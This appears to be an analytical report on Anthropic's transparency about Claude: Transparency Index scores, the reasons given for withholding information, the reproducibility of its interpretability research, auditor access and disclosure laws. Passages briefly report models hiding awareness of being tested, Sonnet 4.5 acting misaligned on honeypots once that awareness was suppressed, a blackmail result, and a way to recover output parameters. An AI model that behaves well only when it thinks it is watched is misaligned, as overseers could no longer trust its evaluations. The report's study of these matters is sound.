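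Anthropic wrote its own report for the Index in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies that left the report to the researchers scored about half as much on average as those that wrote their own, partly because a company can use its report to publish new information. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows that this reluctance was widespread. Of the companies the researchers contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report in 2024, compared with 30% in 2025.

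OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, scored 35. The two companies got the same result on 85 of the 100 questions. Of the other 15, Anthropic earned the point on 13 and OpenAI on two. OpenAI published fuller terms for rewarding people who find flaws in its models, and better explained its policy on deleting users' data. Anthropic had not made clear what happens to a model in training when a user asks it to delete their data. Wan and colleagues add that OpenAI discloses more on a few subjects the questions don't cover, such as the effects of its products on mental health. On this evidence, Anthropic is somewhat more open than OpenAI overall, but neither earned more than three points for disclosing how it built its model.

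IBM earned all 34 of those points. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the Index team, concludes that the differences mostly reflect how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, not industry-wide incentives. The comparison with IBM is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because IBM said its model cost $10 million and lets anyone download the weights, which reveal the model's size and architecture. Writer, which keeps its weights private, earned every point on computing, but its model cost only $7–8 million. Wan and colleagues note that companies disclose the least about computing for the models thought to have used the most. IBM and Writer show that a company can answer these questions, but Anthropic probably has much more to lose by doing so.

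DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is a better comparison because its models compete more directly with Claude. It was much more open than Anthropic about what it had built, publishing the architecture and weights of DeepSeek-R1 and disclosing the training hardware and time. But it was much less open about what happened once people were using the model. It earned no points for downstream safeguards or monitoring after release, and its total was only 32.

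### Who wrote the answers?

The Index researchers compiled the report on Claude 4, though parts of it are in Anthropic's voice, with phrases such as "we think we should receive this point". The researchers searched Anthropic's public documents themselves and also used an automated search agent they had built on Claude 4. They then sent the scored draft to Anthropic, whose staff responded at length.

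According to Wan and colleagues, Anthropic explained missing information on 27 of the 100 questions by saying it is "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Of those questions, 22 are about how Anthropic built the model.

These reasons come from Anthropic itself, but they are brief replies to a questionnaire, not a policy it has argued for in detail. It used the same sentence for carbon emissions, training code and the languages in the data, so the replies don't show whether anyone at the company considered each item separately. Google also withheld a great deal but sometimes gave more specific reasons. For example, it argued that criminals could use details of its training data to plant harmful material in it.

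### What has changed since Claude 4?

Stanford's website still presents the December 2025 edition as the latest, so there is no equivalent score for the models Anthropic released in 2026. For a separate project, the 2026 AI Safety Index, seven experts graded companies' safety practices using public documents and the companies' survey answers, with evidence available up to 3 June. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic led in five of six areas and got a B+ for information sharing. A company can do well on that measure by publishing its safety policies and test results while saying little about its data or computing.

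Anthropic's system cards have become very long. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the June 2026 card for those two models has 319 pages. Since Claude 4, Anthropic has added white-box tests, which it first carried out on Sonnet 4.5. The description of the training data has changed much less. In the June card, Anthropic still calls the data a "proprietary mix", this time of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Mowshowitz's review of the November card for the 5.2 models covers this part under the heading "The Usual Model Training Summary".

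The launch of Fable 5.2 shows how this affects customers. Anthropic says the model writes up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1 and costs less, and that customers who pay double can have it write up to 2.5 times faster still. But Anthropic doesn't publish the size or numerical precision of either version, so customers can't tell whether the extra speed came from a smaller model, less precise arithmetic or better hardware. Any of these could be a good thing, though a business that had tested its software carefully on Fable 5.1 might want to know which change to check for.

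### What users see of Claude's reasoning and instructions

Claude 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers. When this text is long, a smaller model summarises it for the user. Anthropic said about 5% of cases needed a summary and the rest were short enough to show in full. Programmers who build on Claude also receive the full reasoning behind a summary, but only in encrypted form. The Index gives a full point for a summary, so the score does not distinguish between companies that show the original text and those that show only a summary.

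The summaries save users from reading very long passages. They also make it harder for a rival to train its own model on Claude's reasoning, a practice called distillation. Anthropic did not give this as its reason for using summaries in Claude 4, but its later models do have safeguards against distillation. But users have to trust the smaller model to include what matters. The full text can itself be misleading, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding two numbers by a method it had not used, and summarizing it can introduce further errors.

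Anthropic is more open about its system prompts. The one for Claude Opus 4 runs to several pages and covers topics such as when to refuse a request, when to avoid bullet points and how to avoid flattery. It also says that Claude knows no details about Claude models beyond those in the prompt, which do not include the model's size. Users are therefore unlikely to learn unpublished details from Claude.

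The published prompts show how Anthropic handles sensitive subjects. In August 2026, Willison quoted a passage from the prompt for Claude Opus 5 about a recent suspension connected with export controls. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to confirm that the suspension happened and to describe the controls fairly without sharing a personal opinion. Without the published prompt, users who noticed Claude's caution on this subject could not tell whether it came from an instruction or from training.

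However, Claude may receive more than the published prompt. Anthropic has said that it can modify prompts when a response might be harmful, and can add instructions to the system prompt for accounts that break its rules. Users cannot tell from the published prompt whether Anthropic has done either in their conversations.

Fable 5 had a more controversial restriction when Anthropic launched it in June 2026. The company deliberately made the model less helpful for building advanced language models, for example for designing the hardware or systems used to train them. According to the article *Behold Mythos!* on the education site DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's methods included changing the prompt, steering the model's activations and retraining a small part of the model. Researchers had previously used steering to find out what a feature does.

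Anthropic wrote in the system card that, unlike its safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, these safeguards would not be visible to the user. It explained that recent models can speed up AI development and that its terms already forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models. Hiding the restriction makes it harder for a rival to get around. But although anyone who had read the card knew the restriction existed, a university researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether Claude had made a mistake or Anthropic had weakened the answer. Anthropic has since modified the restriction.

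### How well does the competition argument work?

Competition is a good reason to withhold the architecture, training code and detailed data mix, because a rival could copy choices that took Anthropic a lot of time and money to work out. The model's size and the amount of computing used to train it reveal less on their own. Google argues that a competitor who combined them with a summary of the data and architecture could work out more of the developer's approach. This is plausible, but it is a better argument for withholding some of the figures than for withholding all of them.

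Energy use may seem unrelated to trade secrets, but it can reveal roughly how much computing a company used. The Index's example of a good answer shows how. It estimates energy as

energy = total computing ÷ computing per unit of energy

with 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in total and 3.74 × 10²¹ operations per megawatt-hour. This gives about 13,400 megawatt-hours. A rival could run the calculation backwards, though the result would depend on a guess about how efficiently the company used its chips.

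Carbon emissions can reveal energy use in the same way. Meta, which publishes more about this, reported 1,999 tonnes for training its Llama 4 models. Dividing by 0.375 tonnes per megawatt-hour, an average for American data centres that the Index also uses in its example, gives about 5,330 megawatt-hours. Meta separately reported 7.38 million hours of processor time at up to 700 watts per processor, which comes to about 5,170 megawatt-hours. The two estimates differ by 3%, so someone who knows a training run's emissions can infer a good deal about it.

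The competition argument therefore applies to energy and carbon figures for a single training run, but it is much weaker for totals. Anthropic could publish the energy it used to train all its models in a year, which would inform the public about the environmental impact without revealing the figure for any one model. The Index accepts energy figures that include other training runs, as long as the company says so. It also gives the point to a company that says it can't calculate the figure because a supplier hasn't provided the necessary information. Anthropic did neither, and Stanford HAI lists it among ten companies that disclosed nothing about energy, carbon or water.

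A list of the sources of Anthropic's training data would help a rival assemble similar data, but it would also help publishers and authors find out whether Anthropic had used their work. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing their sources, and Anthropic settled one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. Anthropic doesn't mention lawsuits among its reasons, so outsiders can only guess how much they matter. It also didn't say that its contracts prevent it from disclosing what it pays for licensed data, although saying so would have earned it the point in the Index.

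Anthropic publishes partial substitutes for some other items it withholds. It does not disclose how much of its data is in each language, but it publishes Claude's results on a multilingual test, which are probably more useful to most customers. It also does not disclose what the people who produce its training data earn or where they live, but it publishes standards for their wellbeing. Pay rates could help a rival recruit the same workers. A list of countries seems less likely to help a rival do so, and without it outsiders can't easily check whether the standards are working.

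### Security and dangerous test questions

Security is the best reason for keeping the weights private. An attacker who stole them could run Claude without Anthropic's monitoring or safeguards. Anthropic explains this risk in another document and describes some of its defences, such as limiting how fast data can leave its systems. Yet when the Index asked about releasing the weights, Anthropic answered only that they are proprietary. Security is a weaker reason for withholding the number of weights, since knowing it would hardly help an attacker steal them.

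Anthropic also cited security when it declined to provide an organisation chart, saying that publishing one could put staff who do sensitive work at risk. It added that its teams change too often for a chart to stay accurate. The Index's example contains only job titles and team sizes, not the names that could help an attacker choose whom to target, and the researchers would accept approximate proportions. Publishing the share of staff who work on safety would pose little risk to any individual.

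Anthropic earned the point on security breaches because it has a policy on reporting them, but it does not promise to make them public. One of its reasons is that a public report would show attackers its weak points, which is persuasive until Anthropic has fixed the flaw and much less so afterwards. It also said that its security leaders would have to spend time answering "frantic customers" who wanted to know whether the breach had affected them. That is a real burden, but customers who might have lost data have good reason to ask.

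Anthropic does not publish all the questions in its risk tests because some contain dangerous information. This is a strong reason to withhold questions about biological weapons, since a detailed question could itself teach someone a step in making one. It doesn't apply to the coding and customer-service tests that Anthropic used to measure Claude's abilities. When the Index researchers asked for the code and prompts behind those results, Anthropic replied that it uses standard tests available online. But details of the code and prompts can affect the scores. In one customer-service test, for instance, Anthropic added instructions telling Claude to make better use of its reasoning. Anthropic mentioned this in its launch announcement, but outsiders can't repeat the test in the same way without the exact code and prompts.

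Anthropic also keeps tests private because published questions can end up in training data. A model might then memorize the answers and score higher than its ability warrants. This applies to tests of harmless abilities as well as dangerous ones. It is a good reason to keep some questions secret permanently, but the secrecy means the public has to trust Anthropic's account of the results.

The same concern is a reason to disclose more about the tests that are already public. The Index asks companies how much of each test also appears in their training data. A figure such as 1.6% would help readers judge whether a high score reflects skill or memory, without revealing any of the questions. Anthropic gave no figure and didn't explain why. None of the other companies earned this point either.

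### Is the information relevant?

In several answers, Anthropic questioned whether a disclosure would do any good. It wrote that naming the sources of licensed data "does not necessarily make the development more responsible". It also said it did not see how the number of customers with early access reflected how responsibly it was acting, or how the most popular products built on Claude related to AI safety.

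These replies explain the pattern of disclosure better than the sentence about competition does. Anthropic seems to treat transparency mainly as a way to account for safety, and it publishes a great deal about dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. Wan and colleagues want the public to have information that also helps with competition, corporate governance and other kinds of harm. For example, a novelist can legitimately ask whether Claude was trained on her books, even if the answer has no bearing on whether Claude is dangerous.

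Some of the withheld information also matters for safety. The amount of computing used in training gives outsiders a rough idea of how capable a model may be before they test it, and some laws on advanced AI use it to define which models they cover. Knowing a model's size would also help readers of Anthropic's interpretability papers judge how much of the model the researchers had described.

### Does the research mainly improve Anthropic's image?

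A sceptic could argue that interpretability papers and long system cards make Anthropic look open while its products remain opaque. A broader version of this dispute took place in October 2026, after the leak of a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed nine of the company's actions that seemed to conflict with its reputation for caution. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list, which includes deals for $500 billion of computing, a revised safety policy that dropped commitments to slow down unilaterally, and the draft bill, which would have overridden parts of state law. The list does not mention interpretability or the secrecy about Claude's size and data.

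Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company is trying to start a "race to the top", raising standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible. He listed steps that he said had been costly for the business, including strict biological safeguards and, in Mowshowitz's summary, "extensive reports and cards". He accepted that Anthropic had handled some of Calvin's examples badly, and noted that people could suggest an ulterior motive for any step he listed.

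System cards take a lot of work and give critics material to use against Anthropic, and the interpretability papers describe methods that rivals can adopt. A company that cared only about its image would probably not have published the blackmail result, although evidence that a model can scheme may also persuade some customers that it is powerful. Still, Anthropic is most open when this supports its claim to be careful, and least open when it would help competitors or people with a legal claim. A company that sincerely cared about safety and also wanted to protect its business would behave in much the same way, so this pattern isn't enough to establish Anthropic's motives.

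The evidence only partly supports one possible defense of Anthropic, that its rivals disclose no more and publish less research. OpenAI disclosed no more than Anthropic, and Google (41), Meta (31) and xAI (14) scored below Anthropic's 46 on the Index. But IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs disclosed more, and several companies with lower totals than Anthropic, including Meta and DeepSeek, disclosed more about the model itself. The claim about research is harder to check. Google DeepMind also publishes interpretability research, and none of the Index's 100 questions covers such work. Anthropic would probably have scored 46 even if it had published no interpretability research.

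## How much of the interpretability research can outsiders check or repeat?

Outsiders can read Anthropic's interpretability papers and check the published results for mistakes, but they can't load Claude and rerun the experiments. They can, however, try the same methods on open-weight models. If a method works on another model, Anthropic's findings about Claude become more plausible but aren't confirmed, because Claude may work differently.

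### Which models do the papers study?

The table covers the main studies from 2023 to 2026. The publication dates match those in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated feed of the team's papers. Every model listed was a production model except the one-layer transformer, which Anthropic built for research. Where a study used several models, the lag starts at the release of the newest one listed.

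| Study | Main model | Model released | Study published | Lag | A stronger Claude model at the time | Published with the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | Never | October 2023 | – | Claude 2 | Pages for browsing features |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | May 2024 | 11 weeks | Claude 3 Opus | Pages for browsing features |
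| Ameisen and colleagues; Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Interactive graphs and the code that displays them |
| Lindsey | Nine models, the newest being Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | October 2025 | 12 weeks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Prompts |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | April 2026 | 6 months | Claude Opus 4.6 | The prompt for the stories, but not the stories |
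| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | May 2026 | 3 months | Claude Mythos Preview | Training code, and trained autoencoders for open-weight models |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | September to November 2025 | July 2026 | 7 months | Claude Mythos 5 | Invited commentaries |

None of these studies focused on Anthropic's strongest model at the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closest, with a single result from Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic runs white-box tests on its newest models but reports them in system cards. A detailed study takes months, and a smaller model takes fewer resources to analyse, so the lag alone is not a sign that Anthropic is hiding anything.

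Templeton and colleagues studied the exact version of Claude 3 Sonnet that customers were using when the paper came out. Readers could at least compare the paper's claims with the model's public behaviour until Anthropic retired the model.

### What do the methods sections leave out?

Templeton and colleagues write that Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons", so they did not report its size, left the units off some plots, and used a simplified tokenizer (the tool that splits text into tokens). From a plot without units, readers can see that an autoencoder's loss falls steadily as computing increases, but not how much computing Anthropic used. On safety, they refer readers to a general statement of Anthropic's views, and the paper itself doesn't explain why publishing the model's size would be dangerous.

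Ameisen and colleagues describe their small research model more fully than Claude 3.5 Haiku. They report that the research model has 18 layers but give no layer count for Haiku. They also explain that the research model's tokenizer marks capital letters with a separate token, so the model reads "DAG" as that marker followed by "dag". For both models, they disclose the size of the largest transcoder and how much text they trained it on (about 3 billion tokens for the research model's transcoder and 16 billion for Haiku's).

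However, they estimate the computing required only for Google's Gemma 2 models. A transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter model would take about 3.8 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter model would take about 6.9 × 10²¹.

The same figure for Haiku would reveal more than it seems to. Training a cross-layer transcoder takes roughly

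operations ≈ 6 × T × F × D × (1 + n/2)

where T is the number of training tokens, F is the number of features, D is the number of entries in the residual stream and n is the number of layers. Each feature has one list of D weights for reading and, on average, about n/2 lists for writing to the layers above. The 6 is the usual estimate of how many operations each parameter needs per training token. For the smaller Gemma model, which has 26 layers and 2,304 entries, the formula gives 3.9 × 10²⁰, very close to the published estimate.

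Anthropic has published T and F for Haiku. Anyone who also knew the number of operations could calculate D × (1 + n/2) and use it to make a reasonable guess at the model's size. Details about a research tool can therefore reveal information about a product, though Anthropic may have had other reasons for leaving out the number of operations.

Anthropic has not released the trained dictionaries for Claude. Releasing them would cause the same problem, because each feature's direction is a list of D numbers, and a reader could count them to find D. The dictionaries would also be much less useful without Claude's activations to apply them to.

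Fraser-Taliente and colleagues publish the full prompts they used to train and run their natural language autoencoders. They say only that the activations come from "a middle-to-late layer". They describe the training texts but don't publish them. About 95% of the texts resembled pretraining data, and the rest were transcripts from the post-training of earlier Claude models.

Few of these omissions would stop a competent group from building the same tools for another model. They are a bigger obstacle to judging how thoroughly Anthropic examined Claude.

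### What can outsiders use?

Anthropic has released working tools for open-weight models, as well as descriptions of its methods. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), participants in its fellowship programme led the work on the library that draws attribution graphs. They collaborated with Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models. According to *circuit-tracer*, the library's page on the public software index PyPI, users can also test a graph by setting features to chosen values and seeing how the output changes.

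People can generate graphs on Neuronpedia without installing anything. The first version of the library used ordinary transcoders, not the cross-layer kind that Anthropic had used on Claude. Neuronpedia's newsletter, *The Residual Stream*, later announced support for cross-layer transcoders, along with trained ones for Gemma and for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta.

Anthropic released the training code for natural language autoencoders and some trained autoencoders. A commenter in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, an online discussion of the release, lists versions for Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B and two sizes of Gemma 3. Neuronpedia (2026) provides an interface for them and invites people to submit autoencoders they have trained.

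The autoencoders for the open-weight models differ somewhat from those for Claude. For the open-weight models, the researchers gave chat conversations a 50% weight during reinforcement learning, which they did not do for Claude. Measuring how often the Gemma autoencoder invents details therefore gives outsiders only a rough estimate of how often the Claude one does.

A university group could afford some of this work. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that the smaller Gemma transcoder would take roughly 210 hours to train on one H100, a high-end Nvidia processor. The larger one would take about 3,844 hours, 18 times as long, for a model with less than five times as many parameters. Computing time therefore rises quickly for anyone trying to study an open-weight model closer in ability to Claude.

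### What happened when others repeated the work?

Outsiders can sometimes rebuild Anthropic's methods within days. On 25 October 2024, Anthropic published a note on crosscoders, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that finds features shared by several layers or models. GreaterWrong's *Transformer Circuits*, an index of forum posts, lists an open-source replication from two days later.

Several groups have repeated the work on attribution graphs. A team from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues) reviewed the results. By the time of that review, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had written its own library, Goodfire had built a version for internal use, and users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

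The replications reproduced many of the original findings. For example, when prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 used the same two pathways as Claude 3.5 Haiku, one linking Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, and one linking Dallas directly to Austin.

Researchers also used the method to find new mechanisms. The fragment "Because the suspect changed the file" can continue with "he was arrested", where the file is what the suspect changed, or with "was discarded", where "the file" begins a new clause. Llama 3.2 1B has features that track where clauses end, and altering them changed how the model continued the sentence.

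Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests the method on a task that researchers had already explained another way. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, is given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and has to continue with a number greater than 11. Many of the features in the graph made sense, such as one that responds to years ending in a number close to 11 and promotes larger numbers. But another feature promoted even numbers whenever the starting year was odd, which doesn't help with this task. The overall explanation also differed somewhat from the earlier one, probably because training rewards a transcoder for using only a few features at a time.

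A similar doubt applies to a finding about Claude's arithmetic. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead show separate features for particular combinations, such as the one in Haiku for adding 6 and 9. The joint review suggests that transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure into pieces like these. If that happened with Haiku, its graph could describe each sum correctly but miss the general method.

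The review also supports Ameisen and colleagues' choice of cross-layer transcoders. On GPT-2, these generally did better than ordinary transcoders with a similar number of parameters, though not dramatically.

These replications are good evidence that the method isn't limited to Anthropic's models or software. But they are not all fully independent, because several of Anthropic's original researchers co-wrote the review and Anthropic fellows wrote the most widely supported library. The models were also very small, and according to the review, the behaviours found in them were often less "exciting" than those in Haiku.

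The outside replication of the introspection test cast doubt on whether models recognise the concepts they name, so it did more to change how a Claude result should be interpreted. But only Anthropic can run the additional experiments on Claude.

### Which claims about Claude can nobody outside test?

Readers can check some of the evidence. Lindsey and colleagues published interactive versions of the graphs from their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they took the texts that illustrate each feature from open datasets. A reader can look at the examples for a "Texas" feature and decide whether the label fits. But outsiders can't produce a graph for a new prompt, so they can't test the researchers' estimate that the method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, or find out how unusual the published successes are.

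Other findings depend on even more private material. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation that mentioned vodka, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". It seemed to have inferred that the user's first language was Russian.

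The autoencoder's descriptions led the team to faulty training examples, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not. These examples strongly support the descriptions because they are evidence from outside the autoencoder. But an outsider would need the early version of the model, its activations and its training data to confirm the finding.

The readings of hidden evaluation awareness have the same problem. On 10 of 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that Claude suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned a test in what it wrote, so a customer who ran them would find nothing in the answers to confirm or refute the readings.

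### Who gets closer access to Claude?

Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gives people working on AI safety and alignment free credits for its API, the interface through which programmers use Claude. According to Stanford CRFM, Anthropic considers applications on the first Monday of each month. The credits pay for black-box experiments, since the API returns the same kind of output to researchers as to paying customers. The program does not offer nonpublic or experimental models.

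In spring 2026, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. Their contracts allowed Anthropic to review the work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but not to block findings because they were inconvenient. This was a step towards independent research, although it concerned how people use Claude rather than what happens inside it.

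Outsiders can also join Anthropic's research temporarily through its fellowship programme. Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented natural language autoencoders during a fellowship. But Anthropic funds and mentors the fellows, so their work is not outside review.

An experimental service called the Beta Steering API may be the closest outsiders have come to white-box access. In an undated sign-up form, Anthropic offered selected developers "access to steer a subset of Claude's internal features". They could turn a feature up or down and see how Claude's answers changed. Visitors to Golden Gate Claude could see the effect of only one fixed setting. The offer did not include recordings of Claude's activations.

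The terms would have made it hard to use the service for an audit. Anthropic chose the features, could monitor how people used them, and could end anyone's access at any time and for any reason. Users also had to agree not to use steering to bypass Claude's ethical training. That seems to rule out repeating a safety experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet in which amplifying a feature made the model write a scam email.

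There is no public evidence that any outside group has been able to record Claude's activations freely or train its own dictionary on them. When the Stanford researchers asked about special access to Claude 4, Anthropic named only the American and British government institutes, which it said had received early access.

Even the experts Anthropic invited to comment on the J-space paper seem to have depended on the company for experiments on Claude. Neel Nanda ran his replication on an open-weight model. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey, during which the J-space paper changed partly in response to their questions. Few journal referees have that much influence on a study in progress, but Anthropic still ran the experiments.

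### Should auditors be able to look inside?

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors who can only query a model will miss too much. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt would do most to produce a harmful answer, instead of guessing. The auditor can also study the model's internal reasoning, or train it further to check for hidden dangerous abilities. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see information about the model's development, such as its training data and internal test results.

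Anthropic's own study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one of the best arguments for this position. The model took no misaligned actions on the honeypot tests until researchers suppressed its suspicion of being tested. An auditor with black-box access would have had no direct way to find the misaligned actions that then appeared.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box access. Auditors can use it on any kind of model and repeat their queries easily, and the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. Steering, by contrast, puts a model into a state that may never occur in ordinary use. Black-box access also carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' main point, because black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being enough.

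Companies have good reasons to worry about giving outsiders deeper access. If more people and computers can reach the weights, thieves have more ways to steal them. Even activations alone would reveal trade secrets. For example, the number of entries in a single residual stream vector is the model's width.

An outsider who also received the scores for each possible next token could recover some of the parameters themselves. If x is the final vector after rescaling, the scores are s = Ux, where U is the model's last table of parameters. Suppose the outsider collects D such vectors, none of which is a combination of the others, and puts them side by side in a table X, with their scores in a table S. Then

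S = UX, so U = SX⁻¹

U is only a small part of a large model, but the example shows that the risks of reading activations and stealing weights partly overlap.

These objections to giving auditors the raw numbers are much weaker if the numbers stay on the company's computers. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards for doing this. An auditor could run white-box tests remotely through a restricted interface, or work at the company's offices on a secured machine, under a contract with penalties for leaks.

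The Beta Steering API already worked roughly like the first of these, since a developer could adjust a feature and see the effect without receiving any weights. A fuller version could let auditors train a probe on their own examples and receive only its error rate.

An auditor who works remotely has to trust the company to run the right model and return the results unaltered. Supervised work on site would reduce this problem but cost more. Anthropic found that even its study of usage data, which had only three partners, was slow and resource-intensive to run.

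That pilot also revealed a problem that would probably affect audits of Claude's activations. The researchers couldn't read the conversations they were studying, so they first tested their questions on a public collection of chats. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories for conversations with Claude. An auditor who developed a white-box test on Gemma and could run it only once on Claude might be misled in the same way, so a useful arrangement would need to allow time to adjust the test on Claude itself.

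## What must Anthropic disclose by law, and what do outside reviewers see?

Anthropic chooses what to publish about Claude, and outsiders can't run white-box tests on it without the company's help. Laws can require the company to disclose more, and reviewers with an agreement with Anthropic can read documents that the public can't. Much of this information still stays private because the regulators or reviewers who receive it must keep it confidential.

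Four laws matter most for Claude: two in California, one in New York and the European Union's AI Act.

| Law | What a developer must disclose | Who receives it | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model | The public | 1 January 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | Serious incidents, and assessments of risks from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
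| AB 2013 (California) | A summary of the training data | The public | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | A plan for managing catastrophic risks | The public | 1 January 2027 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Serious incidents | The state | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, including size, architecture and computing | Regulators, on request | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training content | The public | 2 August 2025 |

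### California and New York

SB 53 followed a more ambitious bill on the most powerful models, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill and then convened a group of experts to work out a policy framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). SB 53 applies to developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Its main requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, including Anthropic.

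Such a developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. With each new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* pointed out that most leading companies were already doing versions of this, so the main change was that they could now be penalised for stopping. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $17.0 billion.

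Two of the duties under California's SB 53 produce reports that the public can't read straight away. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It must also send the office regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. Both are exempt from the state's public records law, although the office will publish an anonymised yearly summary of incidents from 2027. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, as long as they describe and justify the redactions. The law doesn't require them to publish a model's size, architecture or exact training compute.

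Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of an AI system. Anthropic had endorsed the bill, and Amodei has since said that the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

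Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate who criticised Anthropic's record in October 2026, objected that the compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. In the exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Both may be right about the framework, because SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it manages the risks of using its own models internally, and a company can do that without promising to limit that use.

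California's other law, AB 2013, requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, whether any data is under copyright, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and when it was collected. Stanford CRFM quotes Anthropic's description of Claude 4's training data from a system card that predates the law's start date. That description would meet some of these requirements. It names the kinds of data, states that the public web data runs up to March 2025, and explains that the company's web crawler follows website owners' standard instructions. It doesn't give the number of data points or name the owners. The law doesn't require a list of individual works, so even a complete summary wouldn't tell a novelist whether Claude had been trained on her books.

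New York's RAISE Act will add less than its supporters first intended. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The most important difference is that developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state is also setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. Anthropic has no duties under the act until January.

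### What Europe's regulators can ask for

The EU AI Act covers much more of the information Anthropic withholds. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. An annex lists the required contents, including the model's architecture, number of parameters, training compute, training time and energy use, along with where the training data came from and how the developer selected it. Anthropic declined to give most of these details to the Transparency Index. AI Office officials must protect trade secrets, so their access will not make the details available to European customers and researchers.

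Businesses that build products on Claude are entitled to documentation that helps them understand what the model can and can't do. The EU's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the AI Act, includes a standard form for this documentation. Developers tell regulators how many parameters a model has but give these businesses only a broad range. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would sign the code.

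The public gets a separate summary of the training content. In the Commission's template, developers list the main public datasets and the most heavily used web domains, and state whether they used licensed, user or synthetic data. They give the amount of text as a very broad range, such as more than 10 trillion tokens. The phrase "proprietary mix", which Anthropic still used in a June 2026 system card, would not be enough to complete the template. A publisher could look for its website in the list of domains, but developers don't have to name individual books or articles.

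Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as the Claude 4 models that the Index examined, don't have to comply until August 2027, but newer ones had to comply from the start. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company of Anthropic's size, that is a much more serious threat than California's $1 million fine.

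For the most capable models, the act also requires developers to test for safety, protect against theft and report serious incidents. Under the code, developers send the AI Office a full report on each model's risks, but they need to publish only a summary, and only if doing so helps reduce the risks.

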